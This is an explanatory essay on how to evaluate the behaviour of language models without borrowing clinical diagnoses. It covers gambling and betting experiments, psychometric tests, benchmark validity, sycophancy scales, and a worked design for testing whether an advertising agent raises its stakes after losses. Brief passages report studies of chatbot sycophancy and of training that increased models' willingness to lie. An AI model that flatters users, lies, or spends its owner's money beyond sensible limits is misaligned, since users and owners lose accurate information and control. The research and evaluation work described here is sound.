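A player who cared only about the expected prize would pay any price to enter the game, but people usually offer a small sum. Most of the 28 models also bid low. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them made finite bids, with a median of $10, and at a temperature of zero, 25 did, with a median of $20. The prompt told the models to answer with a number and gave 10, 20 and 100 as examples, so some of the low bids may have copied those examples. A researcher could easily mistake such bids for human caution.

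Huang and colleagues then changed the game in four ways.

- **A limit of 20 tosses.** The expected prize falls from infinity to $21. At the two temperatures, 26 and 25 of the models bid exactly that.
- **One hundred plays, with a $100 cap.** About half of the models bid the cap.
- **More or less money.** The player had either $100 or $10,000, and many models responded weakly or inconsistently to the difference.
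- **Different occupations.** The player had a job with a low, middle or high income, again often with weak or inconsistent effects on the bid.

The typical model bid more to play the 20-toss version than the original game. The 20-toss version can never pay more, so no one who prefers more money should bid more for it. The models probably did so because the limit makes the expected payout easy to calculate, and they then bid that amount. Where the expected payout is infinite, they give a number that sounds reasonable. Asking the models to answer as a human decision-maker often lowered the bids but left most of these patterns unchanged.

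The experiment is evidence that the low bids did not come from general caution. It is weaker evidence that no human would reason this way, since a person who has studied statistics might also bid $21. For prediction, the first conclusion is enough, because a developer who read a $10 bid as a sign of caution would have expected an even lower bid in the limited game.

The same problem can arise when agents work together. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) paired 800 agents in a risky foraging game that 764 people had already played. Both the people and the agents moved towards their partner's preferred level of risk. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, but the agents showed no detectable sign of doing so. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, with attitudes to risk assigned in the prompt, so other models may behave differently.

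## Designing behavioural evaluations without borrowed diagnoses

Researchers who accept that human tests work badly on AI models disagree about the remedy. Some want to write new tests for AI, while others would adapt the human tests and keep any that pass a series of checks.

### Replace human tests or repair them

In their position paper, Sühr and colleagues call on researchers to stop giving models human psychological tests and to develop tests specific to AI instead. Human tests are based on the ways people differ. Anxiety may be a meaningless category for a model, and models may differ from one another in ways that people do not. Sühr and colleagues would first find out how models' behaviour varies and then write a test for those differences. AI researchers also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can change one detail of a question and put it to the same model again.

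Sühr and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. A new test would still lack a defined population of models, and models change so fast that any sample soon goes out of date. Contreras's questionnaire was written for models, yet its scores bore little relation to their behaviour.

Lin would keep an adapted human instrument if it passes checks of its content, reliability and validity. If a questionnaire's expected factors fail to appear in a model's answers, Lin would redesign the questions before giving up on measuring the attribute. Lin's best example is an experiment by Ma and colleagues, who adapted the Implicit Association Test, a test of people's automatic associations between words and ideas. The adapted test measured models' sentiment towards neutral words, and its scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. This is probably the strongest result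 in favour of adapting human instruments. However, both measures concern the sentiment attached to words, so the correlation is less impressive than one with, say, spending decisions would be.

Lin concedes that checks on one version of a model may not hold for the next. Another difficulty is that the adapted test keeps little of the human instrument. Lin's rules remove references to a body or a life history, replace self-descriptions with choices, and usually require a new name. After these changes, the human norms and cut-offs no longer apply. In practice, Lin differs from Sühr and colleagues mainly on whether to begin with a human concept or with observed differences between models.

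In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose profiling models on eight dimensions, including calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), resistance to suggestion and stability across contexts. They prefer profiles to rankings because a model can be more accurate than its rival but worse calibrated. They also want testers to keep changing the questions, since a model can learn to write "I may be wrong" and remain overconfident.

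The eight dimensions are a hypothesis, and some may overlap. A model that always follows the latest message would probably do badly on both resistance to suggestion and stability across contexts. Changing the questions also makes scores harder to compare, unless the testers know how difficult each question is. To estimate that, they would again need answers from a population of models.

### Composite scores in AI benchmarks

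Tests unrelated to clinical screens often have weak evidence of validity too. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare language models. About 78 per cent defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Some 61 per cent described their subject as made up of several parts. Only 53 per cent offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately, though they accept combined scores where no single measure is adequate. The benchmarks date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

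A combined score can also measure something that nobody intended. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor behind the scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. A statistical model that treated size as an influence on ability removed that factor and fitted the data better. A combined score for risk-taking could have the same fault. If larger models are better at calculating odds, they may bet less in several games, and scores on those games would correlate even without a common attitude to risk.

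A total score can hide differences between the behaviours it combines. One example comes from research on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations and rate the chatbot's behaviour, rather than asking the chatbot about itself. The final scale has three items on uncritical agreement, three on obsequiousness and two on excitement, each scored 1 to 5. Raters tended to see excited chatbots favourably and obsequious ones unfavourably, while the results for agreement were mixed.

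If a researcher simply adds up the eight answers, chatbots with different problems can get the same total. A chatbot that scores 5 on each agreement item and 2 on everything else gets 25, and so does one that scores 2 on each agreement item, 3 on each obsequiousness item and 5 on each excitement item. The first endorses whatever the user says, while the second challenges the user in a cheerful tone, so a developer would want to correct them differently.

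Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored higher on all three parts of the scale than chatbots instructed to challenge the user. This evidence is useful but limited, because the instructions described much the same behaviour as the scale's items.

A correlation between two faults does not justify merging them. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, penalty scores for sycophancy and untruthfulness correlated at 0.40 across 8,830 cases. But the same judge gave both scores in a single step, so one could have influenced the other, and 94 per cent of the untruthfulness scores were at the bottom of the scale. The paper does not present the correlation as independent evidence that sycophancy makes models less accurate.

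Some evidence also supports keeping deception separate from sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models further on sycophantic examples, and several measures of misalignment, including willingness to lie on factual questions, rose by less than five percentage points. More sycophancy therefore need not mean much more lying, although a few points would be a large relative increase in a model that hardly ever lied before.

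Risk-taking also has parts that change separately. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often six models playing poker entered a hand and how often they raised the bet early. When the compulsory bets went up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly entered fewer hands, while GPT-5.4 mainly raised less often. A single risk score would have shown a decline in both and hidden this difference. A high score would not necessarily have indicated a fault, either. GPT-5.4 was the most aggressive player, and it won 31 per cent of hands at tables with five other models, where an equal share would be about 17 per cent.

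### An agent with an advertising budget

Suppose a shop plans to let an agent manage its advertising. Each day the agent can spend $20, $40 or $80 on a campaign, or stop. A campaign brings in either twice its cost or nothing. The owner worries that after a campaign fails, the agent will spend more to make up the loss.

**Defining the behaviour.** Lin's workflow starts with the claim that the research should support. The owner needs to know what the agent does, not whether it resembles a human gambler. A suitable definition is that the agent chooses a larger stake, in dollars, after a loss than it would have chosen after a gain with the same balance. The stake is measured in dollars because a loss shrinks the balance, so even an unchanged stake becomes a larger share of it. In the slot machine study, Lee and colleagues found that this share rose by 58 per cent after a single loss when the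 models could choose their bets, and by 10 per cent even when they could not.

**Choosing the indicators.** Lin would keep the function of a human item, drop whatever presupposes a human life, and avoid published wording that the model may have memorised. For example, the PGSI question about returning another day to win back losses could become a spending decision after a failed campaign. The tester leaves out guilt, which has no counterpart here. The tester records whether the agent continues, whether it raises its stake, and by how much, and reports the three results separately.

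The prompt should not give the agent a sensible reason to spend more. Models may infer things from a prompt that the tester did not intend. Lin cites research suggesting that a model told that a product costs $8 instead of $5 may infer that the whole market has changed. An agent that reads about a failed campaign may likewise infer that demand has shifted. The prompt should therefore state that the chance of success is the same every day, whatever happened before. It should not set a sales target, which could make larger stakes reasonable.

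**Adding a matched control.** The tester writes two histories that differ in the last result but lead to the same balance.

| | After a loss | After a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Balance yesterday morning | $640 | $560 |
| Spent yesterday | $40 | $40 |
| Brought in | $0 | $80 |
| Balance now | $600 | $600 |

An agent that considers only its balance, the odds and the days remaining will spend the same amount whichever history it is given. Psychologists could rarely make such a close comparison with people, because people would remember the first history when they read the second.

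**Balancing the options.** If $80 always comes last and an agent always picks the last option, it will raise its stake in every run, and the comparison will correctly show no effect of losses. But a weaker tendency to pick the last option could push both rates so close to 100 per cent that the comparison would miss a real effect. The tester therefore reverses the order of the amounts in half of the runs and also varies the letters that label them.

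**Varying the prompts.** Lin asks for similar results when the tester repeats a prompt, rewords it, or changes the settings. Repetition matters even at a temperature of zero, because numerical differences and unannounced updates can still change the output. The tester might write 12 versions of the prompt, some calling the failed campaign a loss and others calling it a day without sales. Running each version 50 times with each of the two histories takes 1,200 runs, each in a new conversation.

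**Fixing the outcome in advance.** A tester who tries three indicators, four settings and five agents has 60 comparisons, and about three will look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Lin recommends registering one main comparison beforehand, labelling the rest exploratory and disclosing any abandoned prompts. Here the main outcome is the share of runs with a stake above $40 after a loss, minus the share after a gain. The tester also states beforehand what result would count against the claim, such as a difference of less than 10 percentage points. Sühr and colleagues make a similar demand, using the psychologist Paul Meehl's idea that a test should put a theory in "grave danger".

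Suppose the agent raises its stake in 46 per cent of runs after a loss and 21 per cent after a gain, a difference of 25 points. If this difference has a standard deviation of 12 points across the 12 prompts, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 17 to 33. Treating all 1,200 runs as independent would give an interval of 20 to 30, which is too narrow for a claim about new wordings because runs of the same prompt share its peculiarities.

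The result does not show why the agent spends more. The tester could ask fresh copies of the agent to estimate the chance that the next campaign will succeed. Higher estimates after a loss would suggest a mistaken belief that a success is due, which a clearer prompt might correct. The agent's written reasoning can also provide clues, but Lin warns that models may invent reasons after the fact.

**Testing on a second task.** The same agent could buy used equipment for resale, choosing a cheap, medium or expensive lot after a profit or a loss on the last one. If it chooses more expensive lots after losses here too, the behaviour is not specific to advertising. To show that scores on one task predict scores on the other, the tester would need many agents. The behaviour may well not carry over. When Rong and colleagues gave one poker player fewer chips than the others, most models became more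 cautious, although starting with less money is not the same as losing it.

This evaluation tests only single decisions, so the shop should also run whole simulated campaigns and count how often the money runs out. A small increase after each loss could matter more over a month than in one day.

### One result under two names

The result could be described in behavioural terms (the agent "raises its stake after a loss when free to choose") or in clinical terms (the agent "shows signs of gambling disorder"). In the table, the second task is assumed to have given a similar result.

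| Conclusion a reader might draw | Behavioural name suggests it | Clinical name suggests it | Evaluation supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It often raises its stake after a loss in this task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It does so in other tasks | No | Yes | In one other task |
| It cannot stop despite serious harm | No | Yes | No |
| It may hide its losses from the owner | No | Yes | No |
| It has an urge to gamble | No | Yes | No |
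| Its condition is comparable to a patient's | No | Yes | No |

The behavioural name, reported with the percentages and conditions, is enough to justify a practical response, such as forbidding increases on the day after a failure. Using the clinical name adds no evidence and encourages readers to draw four conclusions that the tester never examined.

Lin's rule for such cases is that testers name the measured behaviour by default. They can use a label that marks an analogy, such as "loss-chasing-like", if they argue explicitly that the behaviour shares part of the human concept's meaning. To use the human term itself, they need evidence that the measure works equivalently in people and models. The advertising agent would get the behavioural label, and perhaps the analogy label if the tester could rule out a mistake about the odds.

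A behavioural name can still imply a judgment. Rong and colleagues call early raising in poker "proactiveness", which sounds like a virtue. "Early raising rate" would be more neutral.

Clinical vocabulary can be a useful source of ideas, but researchers can take a hypothesis from the clinic without giving the result a clinical name. Research on gamblers, for example, led Lee and colleagues to look for targets that move during play, which a general test of risk-taking might have missed.

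Names may also affect who is blamed. Sühr and colleagues warn that describing models as human-like can help companies avoid liability. Their example does not involve a diagnosis; it is a chatbot company that argued in court that its product's output was protected speech. Still, if the advertising agent wastes the shop's money, saying it has a gambling problem could distract from the people who let it choose its own stakes.

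### How the clinical name reached the press

News coverage of the gambling study repeated its clinical language and sometimes strengthened it. In *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction, mimicking human behavior*, Ynetnews reported that models in a virtual casino "lose control—just like people do" and suggested that they may develop internal structures resembling human compulsion. The article also listed Claude 3.5 Haiku as two models ("Claude 3.5, and Haiku") and omitted GPT-4.1-mini.

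WDEF's *Study Finds Popular AI Bots Show Signs Of Gambling Addiction* quoted a model's remark that "a win could help recover some of the losses" and described it as evidence of compulsive behaviour. The remark is true of any bet that can win. *Can AI become addicted to gambling?*, an item on the addiction-recovery site DB Recovery Resources, went further and reported as a discovery that language models "can develop human-like gambling addiction". People who visit such a site for help with their own gambling have particular reason to take the term literally.

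This interpretation was already in the 2025 version of the study, which claimed to have found human-like addiction mechanisms, but journalists could have described the experiment differently. Outlook Respawn's *AI Chatbots Display Human Gambling Flaws* referred to "gambling-like behavior" and irrational betting, and still explained why the results might matter for trading and investment advice.

In the 2026 version, Lee and colleagues say that "addiction-like" does not imply craving or withdrawal, and that they make no claim about suffering or subjective experience. But they also write that the models' behaviour "follows the clinical criteria of pathological gambling", although their slot machine has no counterpart for most of those criteria. Their title, which DB Recovery Resources quoted, is still a question about whether language models can develop gambling addiction.
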